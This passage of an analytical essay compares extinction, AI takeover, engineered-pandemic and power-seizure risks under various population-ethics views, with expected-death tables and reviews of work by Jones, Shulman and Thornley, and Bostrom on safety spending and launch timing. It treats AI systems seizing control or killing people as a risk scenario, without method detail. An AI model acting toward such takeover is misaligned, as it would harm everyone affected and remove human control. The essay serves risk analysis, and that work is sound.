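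Person-affecting views avoid this demand, but many of them have the opposite problem. Suppose everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no later generations unless one person scratches a finger and feels a moment's pain. Some of these views imply that scratching the finger would be wrong, and others that it would be optional, no matter how many good lives would follow. *Repugnance and replacement*, a forum post, notes that some also imply the repugnant conclusion when there are three options instead of two.

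One might try to repair the total view. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ from each person's wellbeing before adding up:

$$V = \sum_i (w_i - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 5$, lives at level 1 make the world worse, so two trillion of them are no longer better than 10 billion flourishing people. But in a long dictatorship where everyone lives at level 3, each new subject subtracts 2 from the world's value. After enough generations, the dictatorship is worse than extinction, although all its subjects have lives worth living. Critical-level views also imply the "sadistic conclusion" that adding a few people with terrible lives is sometimes better than adding many people with lives worth living.

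Greaves reports several theorems, each proving that no way of ordering populations can meet all of a short list of conditions that seem obviously right. The conditions include avoiding the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. Finding a better formula therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Some philosophers have decided that accepting the repugnant conclusion is easier than giving up any of the other conditions. Ben can do the same, but Ana can fairly point out that his view then also violates a condition that seems obviously right.

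### Losses beyond the deaths

People who reject the total view can still think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views, on which extinction is bad only because of the deaths, from further-loss views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss. The total view is only one of the further-loss views. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

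Johann Frick's explanation is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable as an end and not just for what it produces. The right response to something with final value is to sustain it, as people try to preserve a species or a great work of art. This gives us a reason to keep humanity going but no reason to make it larger. It also separates extinction sharply from the 99% die-off, because 80 million survivors are enough to keep humanity going. Frick's argument doesn't include a figure for how bad the loss of humanity would be, but if Ana accepted the argument and judged that loss to be as bad as another 8 billion deaths, extinction would be about twice as bad as the die-off, instead of 1% worse.

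Samuel Scheffler starts from what people now alive care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that much of what they do would then seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little reason to continue if no future patients would benefit. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's, because humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten our ability to lead lives we find valuable far more than our own deaths would.

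Ana could accept this argument without counting any unborn people, because the loss falls on people now alive. The loss would be greatest if people saw extinction coming for decades. Someone who dies in a sudden takeover has no time to lose their sense of purpose, so for them the argument adds something only if a person's life also goes worse when their projects fail without their knowing. The loss would be smaller after a die-off, because the survivors could continue some of those projects.

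### Future misery without future absence

The procreation asymmetry leads to a different ranking, in which a long and miserable dictatorship can matter more than extinction. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 65 billion people would be born under a regime that lasted 500 years. If one in eight of them had a life worse than no life at all, that would be about 8 billion people, as many as are alive now.

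But any long future will contain some bad lives, so an asymmetric view could imply that extinction is a good thing because it prevents them. This follows on what Thornley calls *very hard* views, where future good lives can never make up for future bad ones. Thomas avoids it by letting good lives justify a choice without ever requiring it. On one of the four views Thomas works out, the strength of the reason for choosing option $x$ over option $y$ is

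$$R(x/y) = \big[(N_x - N_y) + (B_x - B_y)\big] \text{ offset by } (G_x - G_y).$$

$N$ is the expected total wellbeing of people who exist under both options. $B$ is the expected total for people who exist under only one option and have bad lives, and $G$ is the expected total for those who exist under only one and have good lives. "Offset" means that good lives can reduce an opposing reason to zero but can't reverse it. We ought to choose $x$ if $R$ is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero.

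Suppose an extinction would come after everyone now alive had died. Preventing it would reduce the present generation's wellbeing by 10 units and add 100 expected units of good future lives. The bracket is −10, and the good lives cancel it, so $R$ is 0 and preventing the extinction is optional. Now suppose that, for the same loss of wellbeing, we could replace a miserable regime with a free society, removing 30 expected units of misery. The bracket is −10 + 30 = 20. The good lives in the free society also favor the change, so they don't cancel any of the bracket. $R$ is 20, so we ought to replace the regime.

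Thomas calls this a *soft* view. On a *hard* view, future good lives can make up for future bad ones but not for harm to people who exist either way. Preventing the late extinction then scores −10, so it would be wrong, while preventing the regime still scores 20. This result doesn't apply to an extinction within our lifetimes, because preventing that would also save people now alive.

Thomas tests soft and hard, narrow and wide views on a choice between doing nothing, removing a risk of extinction and replacing a "drab" future with a great one. In the drab future, lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. A lasting dictatorship could be like this. All four views rule out doing nothing and permit improving the drab future, but none requires removing the extinction risk. This result assumes that the expected misery exceeds the burden on people now alive, and it depends on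 how good lives offset bad ones. Thomas tentatively rejects another version of the narrow, hard view, in which the good lives within the drab future make up for the bad ones there. That version requires doing nothing.

These views are also awkward to use in a ranking because their pairwise verdicts can form a cycle. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can live alone with wellbeing of 100, at 105 with two other people also at 105, or at 95 with the same two people at 125. The second option beats the first because everyone in it does well and Adam gains. The third beats the second because the same people have more wellbeing in total. Yet on a hard view the first beats the third, since Adam should not have to lose 5 units so that two extra people can exist. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because scores always put the options in a single order. Thomas instead borrows a method from voting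 theory that compares options in pairs and accounts for the strength of each verdict. An analyst who keeps the formula $S_k$ can only approximate an asymmetric view.

The table compares the views on the outcomes in the worked example, assuming that the survivors of the die-off rebuild and that their descendants have good lives. The rows for asymmetric views use views like Thomas's.

| View | Do missing future people count after extinction? | 99% die-off compared with extinction | Lasting regime, later lives poor but worth living | Lasting regime, many later lives miserable |
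|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | No | About 1% less bad | Only people now alive count | Only people now alive count |
| Necessitarianism | No | About 1% less bad | Almost only people now alive count | Almost only people now alive count |
| Actualism | Only if humanity in fact survives | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens | Misery counts if the regime happens |
| Asymmetric, narrow | No | Slightly less bad | Little or no harm to later generations | Misery counts |
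| Asymmetric, wide | No | Slightly less bad | Shortfall counts | Misery counts |
| Total view | Yes | Far less bad | Shortfall counts | Misery counts |

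## Ranking by deaths among people now alive

Ana's presentism is the easiest of these views to turn into a ranking because the badness of each outcome in the scoring formula is its death toll.

| Source | Outcome | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Severe pandemic | 10% × 80 million | 8 million |
| Biological misuse | Pandemic that kills 99% of people | 0.5% × 7.92 billion | 39.6 million |
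| Biological misuse | Extinction | 0.01% × 8 billion | 0.8 million |
| AI takeover | Everyone killed | 0.5% × 8 billion | 40 million |
| AI takeover | People alive without control | 1% × 0 | 0 |
| Power seizure | Lasting regime | 2% × 10 million | 0.2 million |

Misuse ranks first with 48.4 million expected deaths, takeover second with 40 million, and power seizure last with 0.2 million. These figures are averages over all possible outcomes. No single outcome kills 48 million people, and the most likely result for each source is that nobody dies.

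If every pandemic that killed 99% of people went on to kill the survivors too, the total for misuse would rise by only 0.4 million, to 48.8 million, because the 99% die-off already includes 99% of the deaths that extinction would cause.

Power seizure comes last partly because the score counts only deaths. Ana also cares about freedom, and in expectation 80 million people end up living under AI systems they can't control, while 160 million live under the lasting regime. If she thought losing control to AI was just over a tenth as bad as dying, takeover would rank above misuse.

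### A lead that depends on one row

About 82% of the expected deaths from misuse come from the scenario in which a pandemic kills 99% of people. Without that scenario, misuse causes 8.8 million expected deaths, and takeover causes more than four times as many.

Even with the row included, takeover leads if the probability of the 99% die-off drops from 0.5% to below about 0.39%. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event that precisely. No pandemic on record has come close to killing 99% of humanity, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, biorisk experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from an engineered pathogen that differed by a factor of a hundred.

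The takeover figure is just as uncertain. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average. At the 1.5% total chance of takeover, that gives about 61 million expected deaths. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyone would die, the figure is 120 million. Either figure would rank takeover first, even if Ana's ethics stayed the same.

### Deaths, life-years and money

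A count of deaths treats a 90-year-old and a 9-year-old alike. An analyst who thinks the child loses more can count life-years, the years people would otherwise have lived. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so the 40 million expected deaths from takeover come to 1.6 billion life-years. If the victims of every pandemic also lost 40 years on average, misuse would come to 1.94 billion and keep the same proportional lead.

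But a severe pandemic might mainly kill old people. If its victims lose only 10 years each, the 8 million expected deaths in the first row amount to 80 million lost life-years instead of 320 million, and the total for misuse drops to about 1.7 billion. Its lead over takeover shrinks from 21% to 6%. The age of the victims matters much less in the worst outcomes, because a disease that kills 99% of people must kill almost everyone of every age.

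The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects a simple death count, but his view doesn't always give the young more weight. He argues that how much a death matters depends partly on how closely the person is connected, psychologically, to the future they lose. A baby has almost no such connection, so on this account a 20-year-old's death can be worse than a baby's, even though the baby loses more years.

Governments usually express the value of reducing risks in money. The *value of a statistical life* comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people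 directly. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Multiplying every death by $14.2 million leaves Ana's ranking unchanged, because money values can change the order only if some deaths get a higher value than others. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* recommended valuing the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. The commission revoked this guidance in February 2026 with its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life*, citing legal and analytical problems and a mismatch with other federal guidance. If 30% of people are under 18 and the severe pandemic kills only adults, the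 double weight raises misuse to the equivalent of 60.5 million adult deaths and takeover to 52 million, so misuse still leads, but by 16% instead of 21%.

Timing can matter more than age. Government analysts discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. According to Shulman and Thornley, the office that reviews US regulations asks agencies to use annual rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as one today. If the pandemics in the worked example could happen now but the takeover was ten years away, the deaths counted for takeover would fall from 40 million to about 20 million.

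Ana might refuse to discount lives in this way, but she would still have a reason to give later catastrophes less weight. The 8 billion people now alive have about 320 billion years left between them, and will live about 77 billion of them in the next decade. Extinction in ten years would therefore take about a quarter fewer years of life from them than extinction today.

### The cost of saving a life-year

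Ana can use a score in life-years to compare preventing extinction with ordinary health spending. Suppose the probabilities in the worked example cover ten years, and that spending $1 billion a year over that period would reduce the chance that a takeover kills everyone by a hundredth, from 0.5% to 0.495%. The $10 billion would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, or the loss of 16 million life-years, at a cost of $25,000 per life or $625 per life-year.

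The cost per life saved depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction was 1% over a century, spread evenly, the same programme would cost $125,000 per life and about $3,100 per life-year. Even that would be cheap by the standards of rich countries. Shulman and Thornley note that US researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life when deciding whether a treatment is worth funding.

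Reducing either risk would cost more per life saved than funding the best global health charities. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of saving a life through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell at about $5,000. At that price, Ana could save five times as many lives through those charities as by reducing the 0.5% risk, and 25 times as many as by reducing the smaller one. She might still prefer to work on extinction if she thought $1 billion a year would reduce the risk by a tenth instead of a hundredth. There is little evidence about how much that spending would reduce the risk, because nobody can observe how often a safety programme has prevented human extinction.

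The same uncertainty affects the choice between spending on misuse and on takeover. If $10 billion also reduced every misuse probability by a hundredth, it would prevent 484,000 expected deaths, more than if it were spent on takeover. If it reduced them by only half as much, spending it on takeover would prevent more.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a much larger package would pass the cost-benefit tests that the US government already uses. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. They combine these risks and spread them evenly over ten decades, which gives a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade. The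 average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their package includes vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

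They then choose assumptions that make the package look worse. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the calculation is

$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}.$$

About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. Counting only those people leaves a benefit of $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

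The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment restates the estimate without giving independent evidence for it. If the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points, it would fail the test for people now alive under the cautious assumptions.

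The result also depends on the choice of unit. As a check, Shulman and Thornley value each healthy life-year at $100,000 and get a benefit of $412 billion. If about 80% of that again goes to people now alive, their share is around $330 billion, less than the package costs. A 0.5-point reduction would still pass easily.

Their calculation leaves out several benefits, including saving foreign lives and preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. They also suggest that preventing a death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might deserve a higher value than preventing one in a traffic accident, since British and American agencies have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer.

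### Jones's model of AI safety spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

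In the model, a typical person has income $y$ and spends $x$ of it on safety. They choose $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x) + \big(1-\delta(x)\big)\beta V,$$

where $u$ is the benefit from today's consumption, $\delta(x)$ is the risk of extinction, and $\beta V$ is the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. The value of future generations is zero in the baseline. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

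$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\delta_0 + \varphi\delta_0 e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending could remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years.

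With these numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation the size of today's population. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different parameters. On average, the best level was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

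The model seems to greatly understate the cost of safety. Giving up 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs a person about 1.6 years' income. In the baseline, the rest of their life is worth about 120 years of consumption once the danger arrives, so lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of what it costs. By Jones's figures, even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' income, or 6% of income a year for a decade.

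The problem appears to be that the formula counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1% average is also too high.

Safety spending could still be a good investment under other assumptions. With all ten years counted, it becomes worthwhile if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the removable risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At an initial risk of 5%, the best level of spending would be about 8% of GDP a year.

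Jones is also far more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about what money can achieve. On his baseline curve, spending $400 billion lowers the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Their package also covers nuclear war and pandemics, which could explain part of the gap because there is more risk to reduce. Still, someone who accepted Jones's curve would reject their package.

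In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should spend significantly more but questions whether the value of a statistical life is the right guide. Jones has to assume that extinction is exactly as bad as all the individual deaths combined. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, but a country that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If one country's safety research prevents human extinction, every country benefits, so each has an incentive to let the others pay.

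Chevalier uses asteroid defence as an example of what governments spend on a risk of this kind. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending reduced the chance of a fatal asteroid strike by about 12 in a million over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. The comparison shows how little governments have been willing to pay, but it doesn't establish how much they should pay. Chevalier suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge.

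Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, raises a problem that matters more for Ana's ranking. Some catastrophes, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power, might not kill anyone. A model based on the value of avoiding death leaves them out, just as the death count gives almost no weight to power seizure. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI.

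Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worries that very large budgets could increase the danger. People who work on AI safety already accuse one another of making things worse, and $100 billion a year could pay for a lot of counterproductive work. In Jones's model, extra money can be wasted but can never raise the risk.

Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that even with a low 1% estimate of the risk, a planner acting for society would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid it. This figure is what safety would be worth if it were available. It doesn't show whether anyone can supply safety at that price, which is the question on which Jones differs most from Shulman and Thornley.

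### Which risk the money would reduce

Ana can therefore support large spending on extinction risk without giving any weight to future generations, if the risk is high enough and the money reduces it enough. But she can't use Jones's model to decide whether to rank takeover above misuse, because existential risk in the model includes both a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity and people who use AI to design a deadly virus.

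Shulman and Thornley's package is mainly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological risks and at most $10 billion is for AI. Most of the money could therefore help against misuse, although the 0.1-point reduction is for the whole package and isn't broken down by part.

The pandemic measures also have a justification that doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost. If pandemics of that size happen about once a century, that reduction would prevent one in five of them. Ana could fund the measures for that reason alone and count any reduction in the risk of a 99% die-off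 as an additional benefit.

Shulman and Thornley find a similar pattern with nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Work to prevent nuclear war therefore ranks higher for saving people now alive than for protecting the long-term future. The same could be true of work to prevent the 99% die-off, which accounts for most of Ana's expected deaths from misuse but would leave 80 million people who might rebuild.

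## Adding the benefits that people now alive would lose

The death count gives no weight to a takeover in which everyone survives, although in the worked example this is twice as likely as a takeover that kills everyone. If AI systems take control and use the world's resources for something else, the survivors could still lose the benefits of well-managed AI, which might have cured their diseases, made them richer or slowed their ageing.

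To count this loss, suppose that each person now alive expects 40 more years, and that AI would give each of them benefits worth $B$ extra years if none of the listed catastrophes happened. These are year-equivalents, so doubling the quality of someone's remaining 40 years counts the same as giving them another 40. $B$ is an average over possible outcomes, including AI turning out to be medically useless, so a 10% chance of 400 extra years and a guaranteed 40 extra years both give $B = 40$.

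Anyone who dies in a catastrophe loses $40 + B$ years. The survivors of a takeover keep their 40 years but lose all of $B$. People under a seized regime lose 30% of $B$, on the invented assumption that the rulers share most of what AI produces. Pandemic survivors lose nothing. In millions of years, the expected losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Takeover: } & 40(40+B) + 80B = 1{,}600 + 120B\\
\text{Misuse: } & 48.4(40+B) = 1{,}936 + 48.4B\\
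\text{Power seizure: } & 0.2(40+B) + 0.3 \times 159.8B \approx 8 + 48.1B.
\end{aligned}$$

Takeover ranks above misuse when $71.6B$ is greater than 336, or when $B$ is more than about 4.7 years. AI could provide a benefit that large without extending anyone's life, by making the remaining 40 years about 12% better.

| Extra years if AI goes well ($B$) | Misuse | Takeover | Power seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
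| 0 | 1.9 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.01 billion |
| 4.7 | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| 40 | 3.9 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1,360 | 68 billion | 165 billion | 65 billion |

If people under the regime lose 30% of $B$, power seizure rises from almost nothing to nearly level with misuse as $B$ increases, but stays below it. If they lost half of $B$ instead, power seizure would rank above misuse once $B$ passed about 61 years.

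### How large the benefits could be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, is best known for an argument about people who don't exist yet. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars and that each could support $10^{10}$ people. Every second of delay in settling it would then cost more than 10 trillion potential lives. This looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (A forum post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, objects that this reasoning is about disasters that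 end all intelligent life, such as an asteroid strike, and so gives little reason to delay AI.)

Bostrom then asks what someone who cares mainly about people already alive should do. If none of these people will live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considers this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it very important but not enough to outweigh everything else. But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to a breakthrough that keeps some of them alive until space is settled. If extra years stay valuable, even a 1% chance of billions of good years could be worth more than an entire ordinary life.

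People now alive would then have an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but they would also need technology to advance quickly enough for them to live to see the benefits. The total view always favours safety over speed, but someone who counts only living people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, work out when most of a person's expected life lies in the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years. At the death rate of Americans aged 30, 0.13% a year, someone who never aged would live for about 770 years on average, with about 94 of those years in the first century. Without a treatment for ageing, the same person has about 50 years left. If $q$ is the chance that a treatment arrives in time and works, the far future contains more of their expected years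 than the next century when

$$(770 - 94)\,q > 94q + 50(1-q),$$

or when $q$ is above about 8%.

They also defend a stronger claim, that for some people now alive the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the next century. Stopping ageing isn't enough to support this claim, because accidents would eventually kill people who didn't age. They rely mainly on uploading, which means scanning someone's brain and running it as a computer simulation. If a simulation continues your life in the way that matters, they argue, two simulations that each run for three years are better for you than one that runs for four. With enough copies, even a small chance of uploading could outweigh everything else. Someone who doubts that simulations would be conscious, or that copies add up in this way, can reject this argument and still accept the one about ageing.

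Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that people who reason this way should fund research on life extension. They also conclude that such people should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, since fast progress probably makes life extension more likely to come in time.

### The cost of delay

Ana ranks takeover first by a wide margin when lost benefits are included, but she may still oppose slowing AI down to prevent it. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would have given each of them 40 extra years, a year's delay loses 2.5 billion years of life. The expected loss from takeover is 6.4 billion years, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of takeover by at least about 39%.

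Economists have studied the same trade-off with higher incomes as the benefit. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simple version of the model, which Markus Academy (2023) summarises from a lecture, a planner chooses how many years $T$ to use an AI that makes consumption grow but might cause extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the value of consumption:

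$$e^{-\delta T}\, u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate, $c_0$ is consumption today and $u$ is the wellbeing it provides. According to The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short account of the work, Jones's models suggest that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for 50 times the income. Forty years of 10% growth with a 1% risk each year would give roughly those numbers.

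The answer depends heavily on how much people who are already rich value extra money. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. If someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years and accept the one-in-three risk. If they value it only a quarter as much, the best choice is to use the AI for about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4%. As Bostrom notes, the planner will accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra consumption soon adds little to a single year, but a longer life gives people more years to enjoy it.

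Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in 2026, is mainly about those longer lives. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He supposes that it could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give people about 1,400 years on average. If launching it would kill everyone with probability $x$, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

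$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a rate $m_0$ before launch and $m_1$ after a successful one, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate $r$. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the remaining risk has fallen to

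$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Faster safety progress lowers $P^*$ because each year of waiting then removes more risk. The table shows Bostrom's results for some of the cases.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
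| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Waiting helps little if safety work makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. In the 10% row, the delays end while AI still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

A more detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, that system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year until then. The best plan is to pause for less than four months once the system is ready. If the planner can also speed up development, it's better to get the system as soon as possible and then pause for about 1.3 years.

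The model seems to overstate the harm from short delays. It gives people an average of 40 more years by setting their death rate at 2.5% a year. For 8 billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of several years. With the actual death rate of just under 0.8%, and safety work reducing the risk by 10% a year, the formula would delay the launch until the risk was about 6% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, this means waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. The more detailed versions also start from the 2.5% rate.

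Other models measure the harm from delay differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the danger from existing AI while a laboratory pauses, but not the deaths from ordinary causes during that time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one.

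A single average also hides disagreements among the people Ana counts. An 80-year-old with cancer might want AI launched this year, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for it to become safer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

A badly designed pause could also increase other risks in the ranking. Bostrom warns that if a government stopped civilian AI work but exempted national security, development might move into the military and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. Ana would then have to subtract the added risk of a coup from the pause's reduction in the risk of AI takeover.

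### Replies to Bostrom

Critics of the 2026 paper mostly accept its arithmetic but object to what it counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that most people don't want what the model implies they should want. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

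In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter argued that if earlier generations had applied his reasoning and counted only themselves, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The commenter also argued that people now alive care about those who come later. Nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive could still have a happy life.

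Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. They spend far less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on services for people alive now. This shows that governments don't weigh future people equally, but Bostrom's calculation gives future people no weight at all. The commenter's example is a good reason to doubt that most people would agree with that.

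As with Scheffler's argument, Ana could include this concern without counting the unborn. If everyone now alive valued humanity's survival as much as two years of their own life, they would lose the equivalent of another 16 billion years in an extinction. That adds 80 million years to the expected loss from takeover and 1.6 million to the expected loss from misuse. It would increase takeover's lead a little and give her another reason to accept delay.

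Häggström's other main objection is that developers would be imposing the risk without consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would have said no. He thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told another critic that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves open whether anyone may act on it without asking the people at risk.

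### Testing the assumptions

The ranking needs much weaker assumptions about life extension than Bostrom's model uses. If success would give people 1,360 extra years, a 0.35% chance of success is enough to make $B = 4.7$. The 1% minimum chance that Bostrom gave in 2003 would make $B = 13.6$.

There is little evidence to support a precise probability of success in slowing ageing. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life extension*, quotes three researchers known for attacking fraudulent anti-ageing products, who agreed that slowing ageing would do far more for health than eliminating heart disease, cancer and stroke. Their agreement is evidence of how valuable success would be, but it is very little help in estimating the probability. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite both an optimistic review of recent research and a warning that treatments may have to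 start at a very young age, which would rule out today's adults.

Life extension might also come without superintelligence. People who survived an AI takeover could still lose it, so takeover might still rank first, but people would lose much less by waiting for safer AI. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AI would then involve no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

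Extra years may also be worth less than the ones people already expect. Many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom uses a degree of caution taken from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. This change alone lowers the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch only from 97% to 93%.

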